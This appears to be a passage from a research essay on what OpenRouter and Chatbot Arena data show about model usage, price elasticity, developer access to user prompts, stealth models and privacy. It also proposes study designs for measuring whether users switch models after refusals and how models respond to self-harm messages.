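Version lag also looks very different in tokens than in shares. Suppose a model handled 70 billion tokens a day in both November 2025 and November 2026, while OpenRouter's total grew from 1 trillion a day to 30 trillion. The model's share would have fallen from 7% to 0.2%, so it would almost disappear from a chart of shares, even though any dangerous ability it has would be in as much use as before. Tokens, or requests where they are available, are therefore a better measure of exposure than shares.

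A simple way to measure lag with the daily rankings is to find the week in which each model's tokens peaked and count the days until they fell below half of that peak. Many models will drop out of the top 50 before then, often because the traffic needed to stay in it has grown. For those, the last day in the rankings is only a lower limit on how long the model stayed above half its peak. The table should also include the date when a developer withdraws a model or redirects its old name to a new one, because users didn't choose that switch.

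The use of old versions is one reason to test more than the newest flagship models, and the heavy use of lower-scoring models is another. In a separate post, Tunguz matched OpenRouter's most used models each week with their scores on an index of test results. Between November 2025 and May 2026, about 82–85% of the tokens went to models that scored more than 10% below the week's best.

### Open-weight and Chinese shares since 2025

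The two large studies from December 2025 give different figures for the open-weight share of OpenRouter's traffic that year, and Demirer and colleagues' paper is also internally inconsistent. In its introduction the share stays below 30%, but in its account of the weekly data the share rises from about 25% in January to 45% in August and falls back to 25% by December. Tunguz reports 22–25% for most of the year, with a brief rise to 35%. The figures differ too much to establish exactly when the share peaked or how high it got.

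The rise in 2026 is clearer. Tunguz reports that by June, open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter's rankings attribute to named models, which excludes the "other" group. If the named models had 62% of all tokens, as the top nine did in late November, the open-weight share of the total was between 43% and 81%. Even the low end is well above the late-2025 level. OpenRouter's monthly reports also cover the open-weight share, and a researcher who cites them should check whether the figure includes "other".

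Chinese models followed a similar path. In the week of November 24, 2025, only one of the nine most used models, MiniMax M2, was Chinese, and a year later six were. The table shows Liu's figures beside those from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*. The "everything else" column is the total minus both groups.

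| Week in 2026 | All tokens | Chinese models | American models | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 7–13 | 127 trillion | 61.2 trillion (48%) | 21.8 trillion (17%) | 44.0 trillion (35%) |
| October 5–11 | 172 trillion | 86.7 trillion (50%) | 19.0 trillion (11%) | 66.3 trillion (39%) |
| November 16–22 | 210 trillion | 111.2 trillion (53%) | 19.2 trillion (9%) | 79.6 trillion (38%) |

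The November figures for each country cover only the nine most used models, and the earlier ones probably do too. Chinese models had 85% of the tokens among those nine. Their share of all OpenRouter traffic was between 53% and 91%, depending on who made the models in "everything else". The American share has the same problem, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each sell many models and the figures leave out those ranked tenth or lower.

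Counting only nine models also produces false swings from week to week. Chu reports that Chinese tokens rose by 51% in the October week, while the total rose by less than 4%. Working backward from those percentages gives a gain of 29 trillion tokens for Chinese models, a gain of 3 trillion for American models, and a loss of 26 trillion for everything else. One or two Chinese models probably moved into the top nine that week, which added all their existing traffic to the count, though a real change that large is possible.

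By late November, Chinese models had led American ones for 30 weeks in a row, so the run began in the last week of April. But Chinese models already accounted for 61% of the tokens in the top ten in February. The lead apparently changed hands at least once in between, which a trend based only on February and November would not show.

The share of usage credited to Chinese models depends on which developers a source counts as Chinese. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) publishes its list, which few press reports do. The list includes TNG Tech, a German company that makes modified versions of DeepSeek's models. Including it is reasonable in a study of where a model's training came from, but wrong in a study of which country's law applies to the developer. Neither way of counting shows where prompts go, since an American host can run a Chinese open-weight model. "Chinese" and "open-weight"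 aren't interchangeable either, because OpenAI and Nvidia also release open-weight models.

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 handled 65 trillion tokens of the November total, or 31% of OpenRouter's traffic that week, so a flaw in that model would matter more than the same flaw in almost any other. Its share of spending on coding, however, is much smaller. Coding makes up 16.2% of all spending on OpenRouter, and according to Liu, Claude Opus 5.5 has 22% of that and the DeepSeek model 5.2%. Spending is probably a better guide than traffic to which models companies trust with expensive work.

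### Why studies disagree about price

*Elasticity* measures how strongly use responds to price. If a 10% price cut brings 10% more use, the elasticity is about 1 (economists write −1, but the minus sign is left out here). A price cut raises total spending if elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if elasticity is below 1. Safeguards can cost money, so a host that screens every request may have to charge more. Elasticity helps predict how much traffic that host would lose.

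*State of AI* finds that price has almost no effect on use. BestHub's *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs* summarizes the result as 0.5–0.7% more use for a 10% price cut, an elasticity of 0.05–0.07. Tunguz concludes from the study that large cost differences do little to move customers to open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues, who also used OpenRouter data, estimate an elasticity of 1.11.

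The two studies compare different things. Aubakirova and Midha compared different models, and found that cheap ones weren't used much more than expensive ones. But expensive models are usually better, so their quality attracts users while their price deters them. Suppose an excellent model costs $10 and a mediocre one $1, and each handles 100 billion tokens a day. Usage is the same at both prices, but the excellent model might still lose users at $20 or gain some at $5.

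Demirer and colleagues removed this problem in steps:

1. They first compared all hosts and open-weight models on the same date, allowing for speed and for how long a prompt each accepts. The elasticity was 0.55.
2. They then compared only hosts of the same model, so that differences in quality between models no longer counted. It rose to 1.08.
3. Finally, they also allowed for each host's usual popularity and for daily changes in demand for each model. It was 1.11.

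The last figure is the most credible of the three, but it's imprecise. The estimate is just above one, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true value could easily be below one. It also partly reflects OpenRouter's own choice of host.

It also measures something narrower than readers may assume. A customer who switches hosts still uses the same model, so demand for the model as a whole should respond less than demand for one host's version of it. Total demand for AI should respond even less, at least in the short run. Lisk's estimate of 0.78 for whole models is consistent with this order, though it was produced with a different method.

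| What the estimate compares | Elasticity | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Different models (*State of AI*) | 0.05–0.07 | Better models cost more |
| Whole models, with an explicit model of substitution (Lisk) | 0.78 | Depends on how the model groups products |
| Hosts of the same model (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.11 | Includes OpenRouter's own choice of host |
| All of OpenRouter, January and November 2026 (from EconoTimes' figures) | 2.1 | Use grew for many reasons besides price |

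The last row divides the logarithm of the 44-fold rise in paid tokens by the logarithm of the fall in the average price. The result is unreliable because it treats all of that growth as a response to price, when most of it presumably came from new customers and agents.

Demirer and colleagues' figure suggests that a host charging 10% more for a model to pay for screening would lose about 10% of its traffic in that model, mostly to competitors that don't screen. Lisk's figure suggests that if every host of the model charged 10% more, together they would lose about 7%. A rule that applied to all hosts would therefore drive away a smaller share of traffic than one host acting alone, and all the users who stayed would have the safeguard.

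Temporary discounts show how price affects usage better than any comparison between models. OpenAI cut the prices of two new models, Terra and Luna, from July 27 to August 14, 2026, and left a third, Sol, at full price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily tokens rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol. Customers therefore spent more on each discounted model, which means an elasticity above 1, unless the discount was more than 82% for Terra or 93% for Luna. The models were new, so some of the growth might have happened anyway, but Sol's small rise suggests that the discounts caused most of it.

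Most of OpenAI's extra share came from other developers, unlike in the Sonnet releases. Prices may explain the difference. Claude 4 Sonnet cost about the same as Claude 3.7, so it was an easy upgrade for people who already used Claude but offered no savings to anyone else.

Nearly a third of the people who tried a discounted model kept using it, close to the usual retention Tunguz describes. But daily tokens were higher after the discount than during it, "mostly thanks to a few whales", as OpenRouter put it on X. A researcher who looked only at tokens would conclude that nearly everyone had stayed.

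### Designing a study of switching after refusals

How much a model achieves by refusing a dangerous request depends on how many users give up rather than get the answer from another model. Kireyev's *RAW* covers only part of this, because it measures whether people stop writing after a refusal but doesn't follow them to other models. OpenRouter follows users between models, but for other purposes. To see what a price increase actually cost customers, OpenRouter (2026) looked at people who had mostly used GPT-5.4 and then moved to GPT-5.5, and compared their requests from three days before the launch with those from four days after it. These two seem to be the closest published work on whether refused users get their answers elsewhere, though a study that combines the two approaches may exist.

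The biggest obstacle to following users between models is that one account is often an app with thousands of users. If a homework app's engineer changes the model from Claude to DeepSeek at noon to save money, every student who got a refusal that morning appears to have left Claude for DeepSeek. Apps can also name a fallback model for OpenRouter to try when the first one fails. If a content filter's block counts as a failure, OpenRouter switches models within a second, without anyone choosing to leave the first one.

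The study therefore needs to follow users within apps that let them choose the model. These are the fields it would need:

| Field | Purpose | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| A stable code for each user | Follow a person instead of an app | Only if the app sends one |
| Time and model of each request | Establish the order of events | In the metadata |
| Who chose the model | Exclude changes by engineers and software | OpenRouter knows about "auto" and fallbacks; the app knows the rest |
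| Whether the answer was a refusal | Identify the event | Needs a classifier run on the text |
| Similarity of the next request | Tell a second attempt from a new topic | Needs the text, or numbers calculated from it |

According to the dates in OpenRouter's *All Blog Posts*, OpenRouter standardized finish reasons in January 2025 and introduced user codes in May 2025. A *finish reason* is a short code for why an answer ended. It can show that a filter cut the answer off, but when a model writes "I can't help with that", the code usually indicates a normal finish. A study that relied on finish reasons would therefore miss most refusals.

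OpenRouter's present sampling wouldn't work either. It takes a random 0.25% of requests, so the chance of catching both a refusal and the request that follows it is one in 160,000. OpenRouter would have to sample users instead and classify all their requests for a few weeks. It could classify the text as it passes through its systems and keep only the labels.

The outcome could be whether the user sends a similar request to a different model within an hour. The comparison group is users who sent a similar request to the same model and got an answer. This group is essential because some users try several models even when the first one answers, and because Kireyev's results suggest that much of the apparent effect of a refusal can come from the kind of prompt that gets refused.

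Suppose there are 10,000 users in each group, with these invented results:

| | After a refusal | After an answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the request to another model | 1,200 | 900 | 300 |
| Of these, to an open-weight model | 600 | 360 | 240 |

Without the comparison group, the paper would report that 12% of users switch after a refusal and that half of them go to open-weight models. The comparison shows that refusals cause only 3% of users to switch, but that about 80% of those (240 of 300) go to open-weight models. The 80% figure assumes that users who would have switched anyway choose the same models after a refusal as they would have without one. Recording whether the second model answered would also be useful, since a user who switches and is refused again gains nothing.

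About 1,600 users per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 12% and 9%, if they all behaved independently. Users of one app share the same instructions and choice of models, so the number needed would be higher. A result that came mostly from one large app would also be weak evidence about the others.

Even after matching on the prompt, the groups may still differ, for instance if the people who get refusals are more stubborn. OpenRouter could help with this because its choice of host has little to do with the user. Suppose two hosts run the same open-weight model, and a hidden system prompt makes it refuse 30% of borderline requests at one and 10% at the other. If 9.9% of users switch models after using the stricter host and 9.3% after using the other, the extra 20 points of refusals caused an extra 0.6 points of switching, which means each refusal raised the chance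 of switching by 3 points.

This design needs far more data, about 38,000 users per host for the same chance of success. It also fails if users leave the stricter host's answers for another reason, such as slowness. Repeating the comparison on harmless requests, which both hosts answer, is a good check for this. If users still switch more often after one host than after the other, refusals aren't the cause.

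Neither design tracks people who leave OpenRouter. Someone who stops sending requests may have given up, opened ChatGPT, or downloaded a model with its safeguards removed. The study should report these users as a separate group. If more people stop after refusals than after answers, the measured switching rate is probably too low and may leave out the most determined users.

Researchers could run a small pilot with WildChat, which had separate pages for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They could find refusals on one page and check whether the same hashed IP address soon sent nearly the same prompt to the other. They would need the full version of the dataset, excluding the months when GPT-4 was unavailable. The pilot would cover only OpenAI's models, but it would give a first estimate of how often people retry a refused prompt on another model, which would help determine how many users a larger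 study needs.

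## Who gets the unpublished data, and how to ask for more

OpenRouter has never published the records needed to study users switching models after a refusal, or for most other studies that require text or a code for each user. Model developers already receive some of these records, partly because OpenRouter and Arena both let them test unreleased models on the platforms' users.

### Who received Arena's prompts

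*The Leaderboard Illusion* combines several sources of data on Chatbot Arena, covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Much of the data was public, but Singh and colleagues also collected 5,800 battles from the site and used prompts that the developer Cohere had received through its own API. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates each developer's share of the arena data from how often its models appeared in battles, because the researchers had no access to other developers' logs. OpenAI had 20.4%, Google 19.2%, and 83 open-weight models together 29.7%. These seem to be shares of model appearances, since they add up to 100% across all model types. Every battle has two models, so OpenAI could have received the prompts from as many as 41% of battles. The estimates don't show how much of the data any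 developer kept or used.

A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it. If another company hosted the model, the developer had to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data on its models. Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%.

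Testing several unreleased versions at once also brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard. They found none from academic labs.

These prompts are useful for training because some of them recur. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different mixtures of data, and its win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when 70% of the mixture was Arena data. In its reply, LMArena objected that this test used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, not Arena's voters. That is a fair objection to claims about the rankings, but the experiment still shows that a developer can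 tune a model to the kind of prompt Arena's users write. Good behavior on Arena prompts may therefore not carry over to other prompts.

LMArena disputed several other points:

- **Open models' share of the data.** LMArena put it at 40.9% and accused the study of reporting 8.8%. The published paper has 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, or 38.6% together, so the two sides now nearly agree.
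- **Secrecy.** Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy. LMSYS (2024) had in fact described it publicly, including private results and samples of up to 20% of the votes for the developer. But LMArena promised in its reply to "explicitly state" in future that developers may test multiple versions, so that part does seem to have been unwritten.
- **The benefit of picking the best score.** Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, though elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena estimated 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

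A rough calculation supports LMArena on the last point. If two models are evenly matched and nobody votes for a tie, the standard error of a score after *n* votes is about 347/√*n* points, or 6.3 points at 3,000 votes. The highest-scoring of 50 identical models will, on average, score 14 points too high (2.25 standard errors). A gain of 100 points would require versions that differ in quality, and much of the gain would then come from choosing a better model rather than from luck.

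The reply did little to answer the complaint about unequal data. LMArena promised in an older version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to publish all the votes behind its leaderboard from July 2025, but only some of the prompts. In the current policy, from April 2026, Arena commits only to releasing "a fraction" of its data. It shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models, and the 20% limit is gone. Only 20% of battles have to be between public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one.

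*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) proposed that Arena release all its data. This would give outsiders the same access as developers, but it would also publish any personal details the filters missed in millions of conversations. Giving vetted researchers the access that developers already have seems a better compromise.

### Unreleased models under assumed names

On August 20, 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter with a million-token context window and no named developer. Users examined its tokenizer and error messages for clues, and the most popular guess was the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. Earlier that year, Pony Alpha turned out to be Z.ai's GLM-5, and Hunter Alpha a model from the phone maker Xiaomi. OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have also tested models anonymously. The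 article suggests that foreign programmers are more willing to try a free mystery model than one from a company they have barely heard of.

OpenRouter calls these *stealth models*. Under its *Stealth Program End User License Agreement*, updated in September 2026, users get free access in return for their content. OpenRouter may collect prompts and answers and share them with the unnamed developer. If the model's listing discloses training, the developer keeps the full text and may train that model on it. OpenRouter attaches a hashed code for each user and contractually bars the developer from identifying users. SiliconANGLE reported that under Ox Alpha's terms, the developer kept the text but did not train on it.

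If the maker of the homework app from the first section had switched to Ox Alpha to save money, the student's chemistry questions would have gone to a company neither of them could name. OpenRouter holds the app maker responsible for having everyone's permission.

The license also restricts safety research. It bars users from bypassing a stealth model's safety measures or publishing confidential technical information about its performance. A jailbreak test could break the first rule, and publishing the results could break the second, so it's safer to wait to run such tests until the developer releases the model under its own name.

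### What the intermediaries sell, and who owns them

Arena sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, and these customers also get samples of the feedback data, which they can use to check the results. It launched the service in September 2025, and by June 2026 it had $100 million in annualized revenue, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies Arena works with.

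When LMArena introduced the service, it promised to evaluate all models by the same method and to keep "key datasets" public. It has a strong reason to keep the first promise, because few developers would pay for a ranking that nobody trusted. The second promise is vaguer, and any data Arena releases for free now competes with its own product.

OpenRouter earns money when customers send requests through it, so it benefits when companies believe they should use many models. Andreessen Horowitz, which employs *State of AI*'s two lead authors, is an investor in OpenRouter. So is CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026). These interests are a good reason to check findings that suit OpenRouter or its investors against the daily rankings where possible, though they don't make the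 study wrong.

Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026. The reported price was more than $7 billion (Fortune) or $8 billion (Albergotti, 2026, *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*). Albergotti argued that OpenRouter could now focus on customer relationships instead of its margin on each request. In its announcement, OpenRouter said that its current commitments were unchanged, that it would not compromise its neutrality for "any parent company", and that it expected the sale to close within weeks. Stripe handles payments for many businesses, so in principle it could link what a company earns with how it uses AI. Neither company has announced a plan to do this.

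OpenRouter states on its data page, "We don't sell prompt data," and says in its privacy documentation that it has never sold or licensed any. However, ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that under OpenRouter's contract, customers who opt in to prompt logging give the company a perpetual license to their content, including the right to sell it in anonymized form.

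Having the right to sell data doesn't mean selling it, so both can be true. The stealth program is harder to reconcile with the claim about licensing, because its terms let OpenRouter sublicense prompts to developers for training. OpenRouter may regard this as part of delivering the service. A researcher who plans to cite the commitment should ask whether it covers stealth models.

### Where to send a request

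OpenRouter invites researchers, journalists, academics and institutions to contact it about data. Its page lists earlier users of its data, but only one of the research projects listed, *State of AI*, clearly drew on private records, and OpenRouter staff co-wrote it. An outside team that gets private data without a co-author from the company may be the first to do so.

Arena's formal program, *Supporting Independent Research in AI Evaluation*, offers up to $50,000 per project and possibly access to datasets under an agreement. Topics include safety and alignment, and Arena describes the funded work as independent by default. Only tenure-track faculty at US institutions can apply, so a student or a researcher abroad needs an eligible partner. Arena calls for proposals twice a year and usually answers in about eight weeks.

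The first seven projects, which Arena announced for spring 2026, include one at Carnegie Mellon on whether cheap training methods can be used to game its leaderboard. That is a good sign for research critical of Arena. None of the seven titles mentions safety. People who don't qualify can still write to Arena, which in its FAQ invites requests for "deeper access".

### A request, worked through

A vague request for "usage data" forces the company to work out what is useful, lawful and safe to share, and the easiest answer is no. A request that fits on one page and specifies the final table is much easier to approve. This one is for OpenRouter:

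> We want to know how often models suggest getting help when someone using a role-play app writes that they want to die, and whether this differs between models. Could you run our classifier on role-play requests for four weeks? It reads the user's last three messages and the model's answer, then labels whether the user seems to mean it about themselves and whether the answer suggests help. Please keep only these two labels, the model's name, and codes for the user and app, and delete the codes after counting. We'd like one table showing how many users per model sent such a message and how many of them got an answer suggesting help. Please leave out any model with fewer than 50 such users, or with users from fewer than five apps. We don't need text, app names, countries or exact times. We'll pay for the computing. You would have 30 days to check our draft for privacy problems and factual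 errors, but we would decide whether to publish.

OpenRouter is well placed to answer this question because a developer could answer it only for its own models. OpenRouter's published categories can't be used to answer it because they probably reflect only the start of the prompt. The classifier therefore needs the user's latest messages as input.

It also needs far more requests than OpenRouter normally samples. Suppose OpenRouter handles 20 million role-play requests in four weeks and one in 2,000 contains such a message. A 0.25% sample would include about 25 of those 10,000 messages, or five per model if they were split evenly among five models. Classifying all 20 million requests at 500 tokens each would take 10 billion tokens and cost $1,000 at 10 cents per million, though the staff time would probably cost OpenRouter more.

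Every extra field makes the request harder to approve and the groups smaller. Knowing the host would be useful because hosts can alter a model's behavior, but splitting each model's data among six hosts would push many groups below the minimum size. It's better to ask for the host in a second request if the first returns odd results.

The table might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Model | Users with such a message | Got an answer suggesting help |
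|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 780 (65%) |
| B | 700 | 280 (40%) |
| C | 310 | 93 (30%) |
| D | Withheld | Withheld |

The minimum applies to users because one person could have sent all 50 messages. It also applies to apps, so that the table doesn't expose one company's product. The table has to exclude apps that send no user codes. OpenRouter should also leave out the column's total, 2,232, because anyone could subtract the other rows from it and learn that model D had 22 users.

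The classifier will confuse some fiction with real distress, so someone has to read a sample of what it flags. Suppose two readers find that 240 of 300 flagged messages are real, or 80%, with a margin of about 5 points. Suppose also that models suggest help in 10% of the false alarms. If *m* is the measured rate, *p* the share of flagged messages that are real, and *f* the rate for false alarms, the true rate is

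(*m* − (1 − *p*) × *f*) / *p*.

For model A this is (0.65 − 0.2 × 0.10) / 0.8, or 79%, and for model B it is 48%. The gap grows from 25 points to 31. This assumes that false alarms are equally common for both models, so the readers should check each model separately if they have enough messages.

It's harder to decide whose messages may be read. OpenRouter can use the text of customers who opted in for the discount, but often the app maker opted in, not the person who wrote about dying. One or two role-play apps that ask their users directly for permission would be a better source. Before contacting OpenRouter, the researcher can first test the classifier on WildChat, whose users agreed to the release of their conversations. That would also show the company that the classifier works.

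The agreement on publishing should be in place before anyone sees results. It should cover unflattering findings and give OpenRouter a deadline for comments but no veto. It should also bind any successor, since OpenRouter is changing owners. The paper will need a few more numbers from OpenRouter, such as how many requests it excluded because of zero-retention settings or missing user codes.

If OpenRouter declines, a large role-play app could run the same classifier on its own traffic. This would cover fewer people, but the app maker already has the text and can ask its users for consent.

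### Consent and contracts

Classifying messages as suicidal is more sensitive than sorting prompts by subject, as OpenRouter does now, and an outside study is a different purpose, so OpenRouter may decide it needs new permission. Under its *Data Processing Agreement*, OpenRouter handles personal data on the customer's behalf, and the agreement has a separate definition for prompts and answers. For business customers, the app maker's approval may therefore matter as much as OpenRouter's. The researcher can make this easier by asking OpenRouter to invite a few apps to take part, though the apps that accept will probably be the ones most confident about their safeguards.

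Contracts with developers are another obstacle. The simplest solution is to exclude stealth models and any model whose developer objects, and to report how much traffic this removes. If a developer with poor results can drop out quietly, the comparison will look better than it should.

### What metadata can reveal without text

Even metadata alone can reveal the subject of a request if it names the model that handled it. Routers that choose between a cheap and an expensive model analyze the prompt to decide, so their choice carries some information about it. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, measured how much information the choice carries, using 1.7 million real requests from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

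Chen ran the requests through RouteLLM, an open-source router, set to send half of ordinary requests to the stronger model. The study compared sensitive requests with ordinary ones of similar length, because length alone can affect routing. Requests involving harassment or self-harm went to the stronger model 19 percentage points less often than ordinary ones, and medical requests 31 points less often. Sexual requests went there 10 points more often.

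A single routing decision reveals little about a person, but a series of them can reveal more. Chen tested this on pairs of people in which one often asked medical questions and the other had asked none. From 20 decisions and the length of each message, Chen could identify the frequent asker 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. With a router that sorts requests by subject, the figure was 92%, which Chen considers an upper estimate. The medical results are exploratory because the labels failed the study's own accuracy check, and the 71% was below the 75% target Chen had set in advance.

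Suppose that frequent medical askers reach the stronger model 35% of the time and other users 50% of the time. Someone's log shows the stronger model for 6 of 20 requests. If each decision is independent, that log is

(0.35 / 0.50)⁶ × (0.65 / 0.50)¹⁴ ≈ 4.6

times as likely for a frequent medical asker. In one part of Chen's data there were 409 such people and 6,520 others, so the odds rise from 0.063 to 0.29, a probability of about 23%. An employer who acted on this would be wrong about most of the people it singled out, which could still do them a lot of harm. For the same reason, metadata like this is a poor tool for detecting misuse, which is usually much rarer than medical questions.

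Employers can often get logs that show the model, time and caller for each request without storing any text. Chen surveyed 11 routers and similar services and found that at least six can keep such logs. On OpenRouter, every member of an organization's account can see the model, cost and timing of everyone else's requests.

The leak Chen measured arises only when software picks the model from the prompt, as OpenRouter's "auto" option does, and not when an app always names the same model. Chen's test of a commercial router was still pending in October, so the size of the leak on OpenRouter is unknown. A researcher can avoid most of the risk by asking for counts instead of a list of each user's requests and leaving out the task labels that the Auto Router can return.

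Chen's results also suggest that the role-play request should include a field for whether the app or the router chose the model. If routers tend to send people who mention self-harm to the cheaper model, those people may get worse answers, and a table broken down only by model wouldn't show that routing was the cause.
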